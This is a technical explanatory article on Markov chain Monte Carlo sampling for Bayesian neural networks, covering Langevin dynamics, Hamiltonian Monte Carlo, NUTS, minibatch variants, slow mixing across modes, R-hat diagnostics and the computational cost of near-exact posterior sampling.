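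The gradient and noise balance exactly only as ε approaches zero. At ε = 0.1, the example chain settles to a variance of 0.360, 8% above the posterior variance of 0.333. Treating each step as a Metropolis-Hastings proposal removes this error, provided the acceptance probability includes the extra factor for unequal proposal probabilities.

A step costs one gradient over the whole training set. The noise is new at every step, however, so the chain still wanders.

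### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) makes long moves by adding momentum. Neal (2011), in *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics*, traces it to a 1987 paper by Duane and others, who used it in particle physics, and describes it in terms of a puck sliding without friction over a surface whose height is U(w). The puck's position is the current setting of the weights. Its momentum, r, has one component per weight. With every mass set to 1, the total energy is

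H(w, r) = U(w) + ½ r·r

An update has three steps.

1. Draw a new momentum r from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 for each component.
2. Simulate the motion with L "leapfrog" steps of size ε. Each one changes r by −(ε/2)∇U(w), then w by εr, then r by −(ε/2)∇U(w) at the new w.
3. Accept the final position with probability min(1, exp(H at start − H at end)). Otherwise count the old position again.

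If the simulated motion were exact, H would stay constant and the chain would accept every proposal, so step 3 corrects only the simulation's error. The position can still change greatly, because the puck trades height for speed. Neal shows that the simple acceptance rule is valid because leapfrog steps are reversible and preserve volume in the combined space of positions and momenta.

In the one-weight example, the gradient of U is 3(w − 1). Suppose the chain is at w = 0 and draws r = 1. With ε = 0.5, the first half step raises r to 1.75, the full step moves w to 0.875, and the last half step raises r to 1.84. The table shows the result after a second such step, and the result when one step of size 1 covers the same simulated time as both steps.

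| | w | r | U(w) | ½r² | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| Two steps of 0.5 | 1.84 | 1.30 | 2.07 | 0.85 | 2.92 |
| One step of 1 | 2.50 | 0.25 | 4.38 | 0.03 | 4.41 |

The two short steps lower the energy slightly, so the chain accepts the move and crosses to the other side of the posterior in one update. The single long step needs half as many gradients, but it raises the energy by 1.41, so the probability of accepting it is about 0.25. If the random number is 0.6, the chain rejects the step and records w = 0 again.

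With L = 1, the leapfrog equations reduce to w′ = w − (ε²/2)∇U(w) + εr, which is a Langevin step with ε² in place of ε. So HMC's advantage comes from keeping the same momentum over many steps. Neal compared HMC with random-walk Metropolis on a two-dimensional Gaussian with correlation 0.98, giving each method 20 steps of size 0.18 per iteration. HMC moved much further per iteration and rejected 9% of its trajectories, while the random walk rejected 37% of its steps. Even if the random walk accepted all 20 steps, it would typically move only about 0.8 in each coordinate, compared with 3.6 for 20 steps in the same direction.

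### The No-U-Turn Sampler

HMC works badly if L is wrong. With too few steps the chain wanders, and with too many the trajectory loops back towards its start and wastes the computation. Hoffman and Gelman (2011), in *The No-U-Turn Sampler*, automated the choice by tracking the quantity

(current position − starting position) · r

This is the rate at which half the squared distance from the start changes. When it turns negative, the trajectory has begun to move back toward the start.

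If the sampler simply stopped at that moment, the chain would no longer sample the posterior, because a trajectory run in reverse might stop somewhere else. The No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS) therefore extends the trajectory by 1 step, then 2, then 4, each time choosing at random whether to go forwards or backwards in simulated time. It stops when the trajectory, or any of the sub-trajectories built by this doubling, starts to turn back on itself. It then picks one of the visited points by a random rule that preserves the posterior. The sampler also tunes ε during a warm-up phase, whose draws the user discards.

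Hoffman and Gelman found NUTS at least as efficient as carefully tuned HMC. Klein found that NUTS gave stable results for BNNs without manual tuning, but noted that it can require up to 2L − 1 gradients per iteration, compared with L for HMC.

### The cost in epochs

The gradient over a training set is a sum with one term per example, so computing it takes about as much arithmetic as an epoch of ordinary training, which is one pass through the data. Each leapfrog step reuses the gradient from the end of the previous step, so an HMC proposal with L leapfrog steps takes about as much arithmetic as L epochs. With 50,000 examples in batches of 100, ordinary training updates the weights 500 times per epoch, while HMC takes one leapfrog step.

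L is the trajectory length divided by the step size. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) recommends a trajectory length of πα/2, where α is the standard deviation of the prior. This is a quarter of the puck's period if the posterior is as wide as the prior. With an α of 0.1 and a step size of 0.00001, for example, one proposal would take about 15,700 epochs. The paper's runs used up to 100,000 leapfrog steps per proposal, with the computation spread over 512 of Google's TPU chips. It presents HMC as a tool for studying the posterior, not as a practical way to train networks.

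Sampling also takes a lot of computation for small networks. Klein counted the arithmetic operations for networks with a few hidden layers, most of them 50 units wide, and found that NUTS needed about 100 times as many as variational inference. NUTS ran for 150 iterations, including warm-up, and variational inference for 150 epochs, so an average NUTS iteration took about as many operations as 100 epochs of variational inference. Neither run was long enough to converge, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much computation each method needs for equally good uncertainty estimates.

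### Langevin dynamics with minibatches

Ordinary training is cheap because it estimates the gradient from a minibatch, a small random sample of the data. Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, applied the same idea to sampling. For a minibatch of n examples out of N, stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) uses the update

w′ = w + (ε/2) [∇ln p(w) + (N/n) × sum of ∇ln p(y | x, w) over the minibatch] + noise with variance ε

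A step costs n/N epochs. SGLD also skips the accept-reject step, which would require a pass over all the data and cancel the saving.

Both shortcuts introduce bias. Without the accept-reject step, nothing corrects the error from finite steps, and the minibatch adds noise to what the algorithm already injects. In the one-weight example, using one of the two training examples at a time puts the gradient off by 1 in either direction. At ε = 0.1, the chain's variance is 11% too large, with 8 percentage points coming from the finite steps and the rest from the minibatch. At ε = 0.01, the excess is only 1%, but the chain needs about ten times as many steps to cover the posterior.

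Welling and Teh's solution is to shrink ε gradually towards zero. The injected noise has variance ε, while the minibatch noise has variance proportional to ε², so the injected noise eventually dominates. The finite-step error also vanishes. Welling and Teh tested this on a two-parameter problem with 100 data points and recovered the posterior accurately, although the run took 10,000 passes through the data.

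Minibatches reduce the total computation by less than they reduce the computation per step. Let α now stand for the ratio of minibatch noise to injected noise, which has to be well below 1. Welling and Teh show that this requirement limits ε to about 4αn/N times the posterior variance. A random walk with this step size needs about N/(4αn) steps to cross the posterior. Since each step takes n/N epochs, the total is 1/(4α) epochs, or 25 epochs for α = 0.01, whatever the size of the minibatch. This estimate assumes that the posterior is equally wide in every direction. If it isn't, the narrowest direction limits the step size and the widest takes longer to cross.

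Skipping the accept-reject step may matter less for predictions than for the weights. Izmailov and colleagues ran HMC with full gradients on CIFAR-10 for 50 iterations without this step, and calculated how often it would have accepted the chain's proposals.

| Step size | Average acceptance probability | Log-likelihood of averaged predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 72.2% | −0.331 |
| 0.00005 | 46.3% | −0.3406 |
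| 0.0001 | 22.2% | −0.3407 |
| 0.0005 | 12.5% | −0.895 |

At a step size of 0.0001, an accept-reject step would have rejected most proposals, yet the log-likelihood was only 0.01 lower than with the smallest step size. At 0.0005, the log-likelihood was much worse. Skipping the accept-reject step therefore removes the automatic protection against a step size that is too large.

### HMC with minibatches

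Replacing the gradient with a minibatch estimate does more damage in HMC than in Langevin dynamics. Chen, Fox and Guestrin (2014), in *Stochastic Gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, compare the minibatch noise to a random wind blowing on the puck. On average the wind adds energy, so the puck travels too far up the slopes. They proved that the chain then no longer converges to the posterior, even with infinitely small steps, if the noise remains.

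An accept-reject step could repair this, but each test needs all the data. Frequent tests are expensive, and if they are rare, the energy drifts so far between them that the chain rejects most proposals. Chen and colleagues added friction instead. With every mass set to 1, each step of stochastic-gradient HMC (SGHMC) is

w ← w + εr

r ← r − ε∇Ũ(w) − εCr + noise with variance 2ε(C − B)

where ∇Ũ is the minibatch estimate of the gradient and C is the strength of the friction. Friction removes energy, and noise with a total variance of 2εC would replace exactly the right amount. The minibatch already supplies some of that noise, so the algorithm adds only the remainder. B is the user's estimate of the minibatch's share. The simplest choice is zero, which becomes accurate as ε shrinks.

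Apart from the added noise, SGHMC is ordinary minibatch training with momentum, and each step takes the same amount of computation. The samples are still biased if the estimate of B is wrong or the steps are too large. Chen and colleagues tested SGHMC on MNIST digits with a network of 100 hidden units. In 800 passes through the data, it reached a low test error faster than SGLD, and both ended with lower error than ordinary training. A single HMC proposal with 1,000 leapfrog steps would take more computation than those 800 passes. But they measured only the error rate, which can be low even if the samples represent the posterior badly.

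### Are HMC and subsampling incompatible?

Betancourt (2015), in *The Fundamental Incompatibility of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and Data Subsampling*, argues that HMC loses its efficiency when it uses minibatches. The error from leapfrog steps shrinks with the step size, so a user can keep the acceptance rate high even in complicated posteriors by taking smaller steps. The error from using only part of the data does not shrink with the step size.

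In the one-weight example, a trajectory that uses only the training example with y = 1, counted twice, follows a posterior centred on 2/3, while one that uses only the example with y = 2, also counted twice, follows a posterior centred on 4/3. The true posterior is centred on 1. Smaller steps would only make each trajectory follow the wrong posterior more accurately.

Drawing a new minibatch at every leapfrog step reduces the bias, because some of the errors cancel. Betancourt shows that the remaining bias depends on the gap between the average minibatch gradient along the trajectory and the full gradient. This bias is guaranteed to vanish only if the trajectory uses every part of the data equally often, which removes the computational advantage of minibatches. The bias also grows with the number of parameters unless the data are so redundant that a small subset contains nearly the same information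 as the whole. In a one-parameter test with 500 data points, trajectories based on 10 points were far off, while those based on 250 were reasonably close.

The argument applies most strongly to long trajectories without friction. SGHMC adds friction to avoid the worst of the bias, but Betancourt objects that friction also makes the sampler lose its direction, which brings back some of the random walk that HMC was meant to avoid. How much this matters depends on how redundant the data are for a given network, and his tests used simple Gaussian distributions, not neural networks.

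Dang, Quiroz and colleagues (2017), in *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with Energy Conserving Subsampling*, agree that naive subsampling fails but argue that other forms of subsampling can work. They compute both the trajectory and the acceptance probability from the same subset, which keeps the two consistent and allows the chain to accept distant proposals. To reduce the noise, they use control variates, which are quick-to-compute approximations of each data point's contribution. The method depends on the quality of these approximations, and good ones are likely to be harder to find for a large neural network than for a simple statistical model.

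### Measuring and controlling the minibatch noise

A more recent method goes back to Langevin dynamics with momentum and friction, but controls the minibatch noise weight by weight. Zambon, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Langevin Dynamics for Sampling of Feedforward Neural Networks Trained with Minibatches*, periodically measure how much the minibatch gradient varies for each weight. The algorithm then adds

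noise variance = total variance required − variance supplied by the minibatch

It also gives a larger mass to any weight whose gradient is too noisy, which slows that weight down and keeps the share of the noise that comes from the minibatch small. The masses are fictitious, so changing them does not change which weight settings are plausible. Keeping the minibatch's share small also makes it safe to ignore correlations between the errors of different weights, which would take a lot of computation to measure in a large network.

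The new method, using minibatches of 1% of the data on a network with 11,160 weights, matched HMC's average training loss, training error and squared size of the weights to within about 2%. HMC moved through weight space faster on that network and on one with 101,610 weights, because a graphics card can process a small dataset in parallel. On a network with about a million weights, the new method covered the full range of distances expected between independent samples, while HMC barely moved from its starting point in the same time.

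The accuracy of the large-scale samples in that speed test is unknown, because HMC could provide a reference only for the smaller network. The test also sampled from a flatter distribution than the ordinary posterior, which should be easier to explore. Zambon and colleagues use a distribution with an adjustable temperature, where a higher temperature gives more probability to networks that fit the data less well. In their formulation, the ordinary posterior has a temperature of one divided by the number of training examples, or about 2 × 10⁻⁷ for the largest network. The speed test used 10⁻⁶, which is five times as high.

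## Why do chains mix slowly in large networks, and what does that do to the uncertainty?

Each draw from a Markov chain starts from the previous one, so successive networks resemble each other. Mixing is how quickly the draws stop depending on the chain's starting point and cover the whole distribution. When mixing is slow, even a long run may contain only a few substantially different predictions for the same input.

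### What a correlated chain is worth

The autocorrelation ρ_t of a quantity, such as a weight or a prediction, is the correlation between its values t steps apart. The effective sample size (ESS) is the number of independent samples that would give the same precision as a chain's N correlated ones:

ESS = N / (1 + 2 × (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …))

Suppose the correlation is 0.99 after one step and decays geometrically as ρ_t = 0.99^t. The correlations then sum to 99, the denominator is 199, and 10,000 steps are equivalent to about 50 independent samples.

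In the earlier one-weight example, a Langevin step with ε = 0.1 moves the weight 15% of the way to the centre and then adds noise, so ρ₁ is 0.85 and 10,000 steps give an ESS of about 810. With ε = 0.01, which reduced the bias, ρ₁ is 0.985 and the ESS falls to 76.

The ESS depends on the quantity being estimated as well as on the chain. In the run with ε = 0.1, the squared distance from the centre has an autocorrelation of only 0.85² = 0.72 after one step, and an ESS of about 1,600. For someone who needs predictions, the relevant ESS is therefore that of the predictions, which can differ greatly from that of the weights.

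### More weights force smaller steps

The effect of dimension is easiest to analyse for an idealised target with d independent, identically distributed components. During an HMC trajectory on such a target, each component moves independently of the others. The components affect one another only in the accept-reject step, which depends on the sum of their energy errors, as *Geometric integrators and the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo method* (2017) explains.

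Over a trajectory of fixed length, the leapfrog error for one component is proportional to ε². Positive and negative errors largely cancel, which leaves a mean error proportional to ε⁴ and a mean total error μ proportional to dε⁴. Neal derives the acceptance rate for large d:

acceptance rate = 2Φ(−√(μ/2))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below z. HMC is most efficient when μ is about 0.41, which gives an acceptance rate of 65%. With ten times as many components and the same step size, μ is 4.1 and the rate drops to 15%. With a hundred times as many, the chain accepts about 6 proposals in a million.

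To keep μ constant, ε has to shrink like d^(−1/4), so a trajectory of the same length needs d^(1/4) times as many steps. Beskos, Pillai and colleagues (2010) proved this rate in *Optimal tuning of the Hybrid Monte-Carlo Algorithm* and compared it with the rates of other methods. Random-walk Metropolis has to shrink its proposals like d^(−1/2). Because its steps go in random directions, the number it needs grows with the inverse square of their size, and so in proportion to d. Langevin dynamics with an accept-reject step has to shrink its moves like d^(−1/6), so by the same squaring the number of steps it needs grows like d^(1/3).

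The table shows the effect of increasing the number of weights from 100 to 1,000,000. The fourth column assumes that computation per step is proportional to the number of weights.

| Method | Growth in steps | Factor in steps | Factor in computation | Best acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-walk Metropolis | d | 10,000 | 100,000,000 | 23% |
| Adjusted Langevin | d^(1/3) | about 22 | about 215,000 | 57% |
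| HMC | d^(1/4) | 10 | 100,000 | 65% |

For HMC, a factor of 10 in steps is modest, and better numerical methods could reduce it. Beskos and colleagues note that with a fourth-order integrator the number of steps would grow only like d^(1/8), a factor of about 3, although each step would take more gradients. *Optimal scaling of MCMC algorithms* (Dobson, Sanz-Serna and Zygalakis, 2026) shows how to build Langevin-like proposals for which the exponent of d is arbitrarily close to zero.

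Dropping the accept-reject step removes the constraint. In *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025) divide a sampler's error into three parts: the effect of a bad starting point, the bias from a finite step size, and the Monte Carlo error from too few samples. They argue that a slightly smaller step size makes the bias negligible compared with the other two errors, so they omit the accept-reject step.

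These growth rates all describe chains that have already reached the posterior, on targets without narrow ridges or separate peaks. Neal remarks that no real problem is like this. Dimension alone therefore explains only a small part of the difficulty with neural networks.

### Narrow and flat directions

For a Gaussian posterior, a leapfrog trajectory becomes unstable when the step size exceeds twice the standard deviation in the narrowest direction. But the chain must also cross the widest direction. If that is R times as wide as the narrowest, HMC needs roughly R steps and a random walk needs roughly R².

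Neal compared HMC with random-walk Metropolis on 100 independent variables whose standard deviations ranged from 0.01 to 1.00. HMC took 150 steps of about 0.013 per trajectory and rejected 13% of its proposals. With the same amount of computation, random-walk Metropolis rejected 75%, and its estimates of the mean had errors about ten times as large for most variables.

Narrow directions also dominate the energy error. In the analysis by Dobson and colleagues, a direction's contribution to the mean error of a Langevin proposal is inversely proportional to the sixth power of its width, so one direction of half the usual width adds as much error as 64 ordinary ones.

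The posterior of a large network can be very wide in some directions and very narrow in others. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Kobialka, Kolb et al., 2026) uses a local approximation to show that the posterior keeps the full width of the prior in any direction that leaves the predictions on the training data unchanged. In other directions, the data may confine it very tightly. This difference in width is why one proposal in the earlier HMC example needed about 15,700 steps.

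Rescaling the weights, which is equivalent to giving them different masses, helps if their posterior widths are known. Correcting for correlations between weights requires a covariance matrix, which has a trillion entries for a million weights.

No fixed rescaling works if the flat directions curve. For example, a network that computes w₂ × ReLU(w₁x) gives identical outputs when (w₁, w₂) is (1, 1), (2, 0.5), (4, 0.25) or any other positive pair whose product is 1. These pairs form a curved ridge. A small move straight across the ridge changes the product by about 1.4 times the distance moved at (1, 1) but about 4 times at (4, 0.25), so the ridge is just over a third as wide at the second point.

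A step size that suits the wide part of such a ridge may be unstable in the narrow part. Neal warns that a chain tuned in a wide region may never enter a narrow one, even if the narrow region holds substantial probability. The run would then give a badly wrong answer with no obvious sign of a problem.

### Barriers between modes

A mode is a peak of the posterior. To move between modes, a chain must pass through settings that fit the data less well or that the prior makes less plausible. If U, the negative logarithm of likelihood times prior, is higher by h at the lowest point of the barrier than at the starting mode, the time to cross grows roughly like e^h, which is a factor of 22,000 for h = 10 and nearly 500 million for h = 20.

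Momentum doesn't remove this exponential. In one dimension, an HMC trajectory that starts at the bottom of a valley can clear a barrier of height 10 only if its initial kinetic energy, ½r², exceeds 10, which happens in about 8 of every million random draws of the momentum r. Neal therefore considers HMC as vulnerable to isolated modes as other methods that make local moves.

Barriers can be high even when they look low in an ordinary training plot, because U adds up the loss over all training examples. Suppose the best path between two modes raises the average loss by 0.001 nats per example. With 50,000 examples, the barrier is 50, and e^50 is about 5 × 10²¹. Researchers who train networks by optimisation have found paths of nearly constant loss between separately trained networks, but a sampler can't necessarily follow them.

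In *Connecting the Dots*, Sommer, Wimmer and colleagues (2024) ran ten chains on a seven-layer network to see where the separation occurs. The weights stayed in distinct clusters in the first layer, spread out and merged in the middle layers, and concentrated again in the output layer. The researchers conjecture that units in the middle layers are freer to exchange roles, while those in the first and output layers have to match the input or the output.

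Extra weights may make barriers less of a problem. Kobialka and colleagues found that chains in small networks stayed in separate clusters, whereas in wider networks the distributions of individual weights overlapped and resembled the prior. Some of their runs collected 10 million samples from 10,000 chains, but on small tabular datasets. Barriers could also exist in the full weight space even when plots of one or two weights look smooth.

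### Does it matter if a chain misses identical networks?

Many modes are copies of the same network. Exchanging two hidden units, together with all their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the output unchanged. So does reversing the sign of all the weights into and out of a tanh unit, because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x). A layer of n tanh units therefore has

n! × 2^n

equivalent settings. This is 48 for 3 units and 1.31 × 10²⁵⁴ for 128, as Wiese, Wimmer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Efficient MCMC Sampling in Bayesian Neural Networks by Exploiting Symmetry*, calculate. The counts for successive layers multiply, so a network with three layers of 16 units has about 2.6 × 10⁵⁴ copies of each setting.

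*Challenges in Markov chain Monte Carlo for Bayesian neural networks* (2019) links these symmetries to low acceptance rates and to chains trapped in local modes. No chain could visit all the copies, but predictions don't require it if the prior treats the copies alike. A bell curve of equal width for every weight is one such prior. Each copy then has the same posterior probability and the same outputs, so an average over one copy equals the average over all of them. Wiese and colleagues prove this for networks with finitely many symmetries, apart from a negligible set of boundary cases.

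A chain mixes well in weight space if it moves freely among parameter settings, and in function space if its predictions cover the range that the posterior supports. Poor mixing in weight space is harmless when the chain misses only modes that represent the same functions as those it visits, but it distorts predictions when the missed modes represent different functions.

Wiese and colleagues found such modes when they sampled a network of three tanh units on a synthetic dataset. After they mapped all the samples to a single symmetric copy, three clusters remained, each with a different fit to the data. A method confined to one cluster would have missed the other two.

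One remedy is to run many chains from different starting points. If chains end up in three such modes with probabilities of 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08, then 1,274 chains are enough to reach all three with 99% probability, according to Wiese and colleagues' bound. The bound is very loose. A direct calculation gives 56 chains, since the chance that all 56 miss the rarest mode is 0.92⁵⁶, or 0.9%. Both calculations require the mode probabilities, which nobody knows for a real network.

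One experiment compared 1,274 chains that contributed one sample each with a single chain that contributed 1,274 samples. Across nine datasets and two small networks, the many chains matched or beat the single chain's test log-likelihood in 16 of 18 cases. The difference was large in one case (3.31 versus 0.15) but small or zero in many others. The many chains also used far more computation, since each had a warm-up of 1,024 iterations.

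Pooling chains that are each stuck in one mode can weight the modes wrongly, and running more chains does not fix this. Suppose one mode holds 90% of the posterior probability and predicts pneumonia with probability 0.9, while another holds 10% and predicts 0.3. The posterior predictive probability is 0.84. If half the random starts lead to each mode and no chain crosses between them, the pooled prediction is 0.60. The share of chains in a mode reflects how easy it is to reach from the starting points, so Neal says that combining runs that are each stuck in one mode is not valid. The pooled prediction may still be better than any single chain's, but it isn't the exact posterior predictive.

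### How slow mixing distorts the uncertainty

The milder problem is random error. If a chain covers the whole posterior, the error of an averaged prediction is about

posterior standard deviation / √ESS

where the standard deviation measures how much the sampled networks' predictions vary. Suppose that their probabilities for a diagnosis have a mean of 0.94 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and that the system answers only above 0.95. With an ESS of 50, the error is 0.014, and about one run in four would wrongly put the average above the threshold. With an ESS of 10,000, the error is 0.001 and this would practically never happen.

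A chain stuck in one region does more harm, because it leaves out the disagreement between regions. In the earlier example, half the plausible networks predicted 10, half predicted 14, and the noise variance was 1. A chain confined to the first group gives an epistemic variance of 0 instead of 4, and its 90% interval runs from about 8.4 to 11.6. If the full posterior is right, that interval contains the true value only about 45% of the time.

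The ESS usually doesn't show whether a chain has missed modes. A chain can move quickly around one mode and miss every other, yet have low autocorrelation and a large computed ESS, because the estimate uses only the places the chain has visited.

Experiments on small networks are consistent with this. Sommer, Wimmer and colleagues used NUTS on a tanh network with two layers of 16 units and measured how often its intervals contained the true values. With few chains or few samples per chain, the intervals were too narrow. Coverage approached the stated level as either number rose. In another experiment, adding chains improved test log-likelihood more than average error, which suggests that the extra chains mainly improved the uncertainty estimates.

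Kobialka and colleagues found that the test log-likelihood levelled off after about 10 to 20 chains, which they regard as a sign that sampling is feasible in practice. This plateau shows that further chains from the same procedure add little, but the procedure could still miss important modes or give them the wrong weights.

Slow mixing can also make the uncertainty too large. A chain that has not yet moved from its random start to the plausible region contributes networks that fit the data badly, which can increase the disagreement among the sampled networks. In Sommer, Wimmer and colleagues' tests, many chains for ReLU networks stayed close to their starting points and predicted worse than linear regression. The comparisons of NUTS networks with other models excluded such chains, so those results describe successful chains rather than typical ones.

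### Can diagnostics detect poor mixing?

The standard diagnostic, R̂ ("R-hat"), compares several chains. For long chains it is approximately

R̂ ≈ √(1 + variance between the chains' means / average variance within a chain)

If all the chains have covered the same distribution, their means nearly agree and R̂ is close to 1. Users once accepted values up to 1.1, which allowed the variance between means to reach 21% of the variance within chains. The modern threshold of 1.01 allows about 2%.

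R̂ mostly detects symmetry when it is computed on weights. In a network that computes w₂ × tanh(w₁x), one chain may stay near (1, 1) and another near (−1, −1). If each weight has a variance of 0.01 within its chain, R̂ is about 14, although both chains make the same predictions. Sommer, Wimmer and colleagues also found that weights in later layers vary more within each chain, which lowers their R̂, so averaging R̂ over all weights can hide the separation between chains in the first layer.

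An alternative is to compute R̂ from predictions, and Izmailov and colleagues' large HMC runs mixed better by that measure. But this R̂ can be misleadingly low. With the mode probabilities of 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08, four chains all end up in the largest mode 11% of the time, and R̂ is then close to 1 for every quantity. Different modes may also give similar predictions on ordinary test inputs but different ones on unfamiliar inputs, where epistemic uncertainty matters most.

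The result also depends on which summary of the chains is used. Sommer, Wimmer and colleagues got values near 1.1 from the chains' average prediction errors, but often much worse ones from their log-likelihoods, which also reflect uncertainty.

They also object that R̂ penalises chains for disagreeing, even though pooled predictions are good because the chains visit different modes. Sommer and Rügamer likewise warn that function-space diagnostics can encourage a misleading uniformity. This is a fair point about usefulness, but a high R̂ for predictions is still sound evidence that the chains have not converged, since chains that had each covered the whole posterior would agree.

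Sommer, Wimmer and colleagues propose checking each chain separately. One test splits a chain into four parts and computes R̂ between them. Another tracks the log-likelihood of the chain's running average and stops when it levels off. Both can show that a chain has settled where it is, but neither can detect a mode the chain has never visited. Sommer and Rügamer accept that nobody can guarantee convergence for a large BNN with a realistic budget, but they defend sampling because it often predicts better than the alternatives.

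### When does theory guarantee fast sampling?

Proofs of fast mixing usually require a log-concave density, meaning that its logarithm curves downwards or is flat in every direction. Such a density has no separate modes, and known algorithms can sample it in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the number of parameters. Neural network posteriors are not log-concave in general.

McDonald and Barron (2024), in *Rapid Bayesian Computation and Estimation for Neural Networks via Log-Concave Coupling*, found a way around this for one class of networks. They add an auxiliary variable for every combination of training example and hidden unit, equal to the unit's input for that example plus Gaussian noise. Fixing these variables pulls the weights towards values that match them, strongly enough to make the distribution of the weights log-concave. If the distribution of the auxiliary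 variables is also log-concave, one can draw them first and then the weights, without crossing a barrier.

Their proof has several conditions, for a network with K hidden units, d inputs and N training examples:

- The network has one hidden layer, and its output weights are fixed.
- The activation function is smooth, which includes tanh but not the ordinary ReLU.
- The prior is uniform over all settings in which the absolute values of each unit's weights sum to at most 1.
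- The number of sampled weights satisfies Kd ≥ C(βN)², where β is the strength given to the data (one over the noise variance in an ordinary posterior) and C depends on the scale of the data and the network.
- K is no larger than about βN divided by a logarithmic term.

These conditions are far from normal practice. Even when the network's output scale is 1, C is above 150. With 1,000 training examples and β = 1, the theorem then requires more than 150 million weights but allows only about 44 hidden units, so each unit would need over 3 million inputs. McDonald and Barron note that repeating the inputs can bring d up to the required size, and they conjecture that a sharper proof would need only Kd > CβN.

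Fast sampling also doesn't guarantee good predictions. There are bounds on prediction error for a similar, discrete prior, but they hold under conditions that conflict with those for fast sampling. A guarantee for all networks and datasets is unlikely, since perfectly fitting even a network with one hidden layer is NP-hard in the worst case.

### The total cost

The computation needed to sample a posterior is

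gradients per step × steps per effective sample × effective samples

plus the warm-up of each chain. Here a step is one full update, so an HMC step includes all the gradients of its trajectory. Every later prediction takes S forward passes, one for each stored network.

The number of effective samples needed depends on the precision the user wants, not on the size of the network. If predictions vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, an error of 0.01 takes 100 effective samples and an error of 0.005 takes 400. The number of gradients per step and the number of steps per effective sample depend on the sampler and the shape of the posterior, and reducing one tends to increase the other.

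An average NUTS iteration in Klein's small networks took about as much arithmetic as 100 training epochs. Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues report that the effective sample size of NUTS in BNNs is typically around 10% of the number of samples, or one effective sample per ten iterations. At those rates, 100 effective samples would take roughly 100 × 10 × 100 = 100,000 epochs' worth of arithmetic, a thousand times as much as an ordinary training run of 100 epochs.

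Minibatch Langevin dynamics with 1% of the data per step would need only about 200 epochs for the same ESS if the autocorrelation after one step were 0.99. At 0.9999, it would need about 20,000. We therefore can't estimate a method's total computation well from its computation per step without measuring how fast it mixes. Minibatches also add a bias that the ESS does not measure.

The computation needed for prediction can be easier to reduce. In the chain with 10,000 steps and an ESS of 50, keeping every hundredth network leaves 100 networks with an ESS of about 46, so each prediction takes 1% of the computation and loses little precision. Sommer and Rügamer estimate that predictions from recent sampled BNNs can take up to 1,000 times as much computation as those from one network. They still advise against routine thinning and would instead store most of the samples and compress them later,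 because the best subset depends on whether the user needs an average or the probability of a rare outcome.

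## What did near-exact sampling show about real posteriors?

Most experiments with BNNs up to 2021 used no more than 1,000 to 5,000 epochs of computation, according to slides by Izmailov and colleagues. Their HMC experiment on CIFAR-10 used more than 60 million epochs. They wanted the most accurate posterior samples they could get from a realistic network, to learn how a BNN predicts without the errors of a crude approximation and how far methods that use less compute depart from those predictions.

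### Design and cost

The experiment used ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It also used a text network, the CNN-LSTM, to classify film reviews in the IMDB dataset as positive or negative.

Izmailov and colleagues changed some standard parts of ResNet-20 to suit HMC. Batch normalisation makes the output for one training image depend on the other images in its batch, so they replaced it with a method that treats each image separately. They replaced ReLUs with a smooth function, which raised the acceptance rate. They also left out data augmentation, which trains the network on randomly flipped and shifted copies of the images. With augmentation, the computed likelihood would vary randomly between evaluations, and its average would not be a valid likelihood.

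The researchers divided each gradient computation among 512 TPU chips and used 40,960 of the 50,000 CIFAR training images so that each chip had exactly 80 images. One HMC iteration on CIFAR took about an hour, so a chain of 290 iterations took about 12 days.

The number of leapfrog steps follows from the recommended trajectory length, πα/2. A prior variance of 1/5 gives α = 0.447 and a length of 0.702, which takes 70,248 steps of size 0.00001. Each of the three CIFAR-10 chains discarded 50 iterations as warm-up and kept 240, so the total was

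3 × 290 × 70,248 ≈ 61 million epochs

The same calculation gives the cost of the other runs.

| Dataset | Leapfrog steps per iteration | Iterations, three chains | Epochs | Networks kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 70,248 | 870 | 61 million | 720 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70,248 | 270 | 19 million | 120 |
| IMDB | 24,836 | 1,350 | 34 million | 1,200 |

The CIFAR-10 run used about 2,400 times as much computation as a deep ensemble of 50 networks, which took 25,000 epochs in total. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks trained separately from different random starts.

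There was little room to reduce the computation, because larger steps sharply lowered the acceptance probability in the step-size test described earlier, and shorter trajectories lowered accuracy and log-likelihood. The samples also supported the assumption used to set the trajectory length, that the posterior is about as wide as the prior. For most weights, the standard deviation across samples was close to the prior's. The data therefore tell us very little about most individual weights, even though they strongly constrain the predictions.

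### Did the chains mix?

Izmailov and colleagues computed R̂ for every weight and for every class probability on the test set. About 91% of the probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDB had an R̂ below 1.1. R̂ was also low for most weights, but very high for some. In a draft of the paper, the plot scales ran to about 60 for the CIFAR-10 weights and about 4 for the probabilities. The chains clearly sampled different regions of weight space.

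How reassuring the 91% is depends on what a value of 1.1 allows. The experiment used a version of R̂ without the square root. For three chains it is approximately

R̂ ≈ 1 + (4/3) × (variance between the chains' means / average variance within a chain)

A value of 1.1 then allows the variance between chain means to reach about 8% of the variance within chains, compared with 21% for the traditional threshold and 2% for the modern one. If every chain has covered the whole posterior, this ratio is about one divided by a chain's effective sample size, so a probability can pass even when a chain's 240 samples are worth only about 13 independent ones.

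With so few chains, a low R̂ can also occur by chance. If the true ratio is 20%, three chains will pass about a third of the time. *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* (2019), which recommends the 1.01 threshold, warns that R̂ can dip below 1.1 well before convergence. *Revisiting the Gelman-Rubin Diagnostic* (2018) gives an example in which R̂ was 1.0053 but the estimated distribution was still far from the true one.

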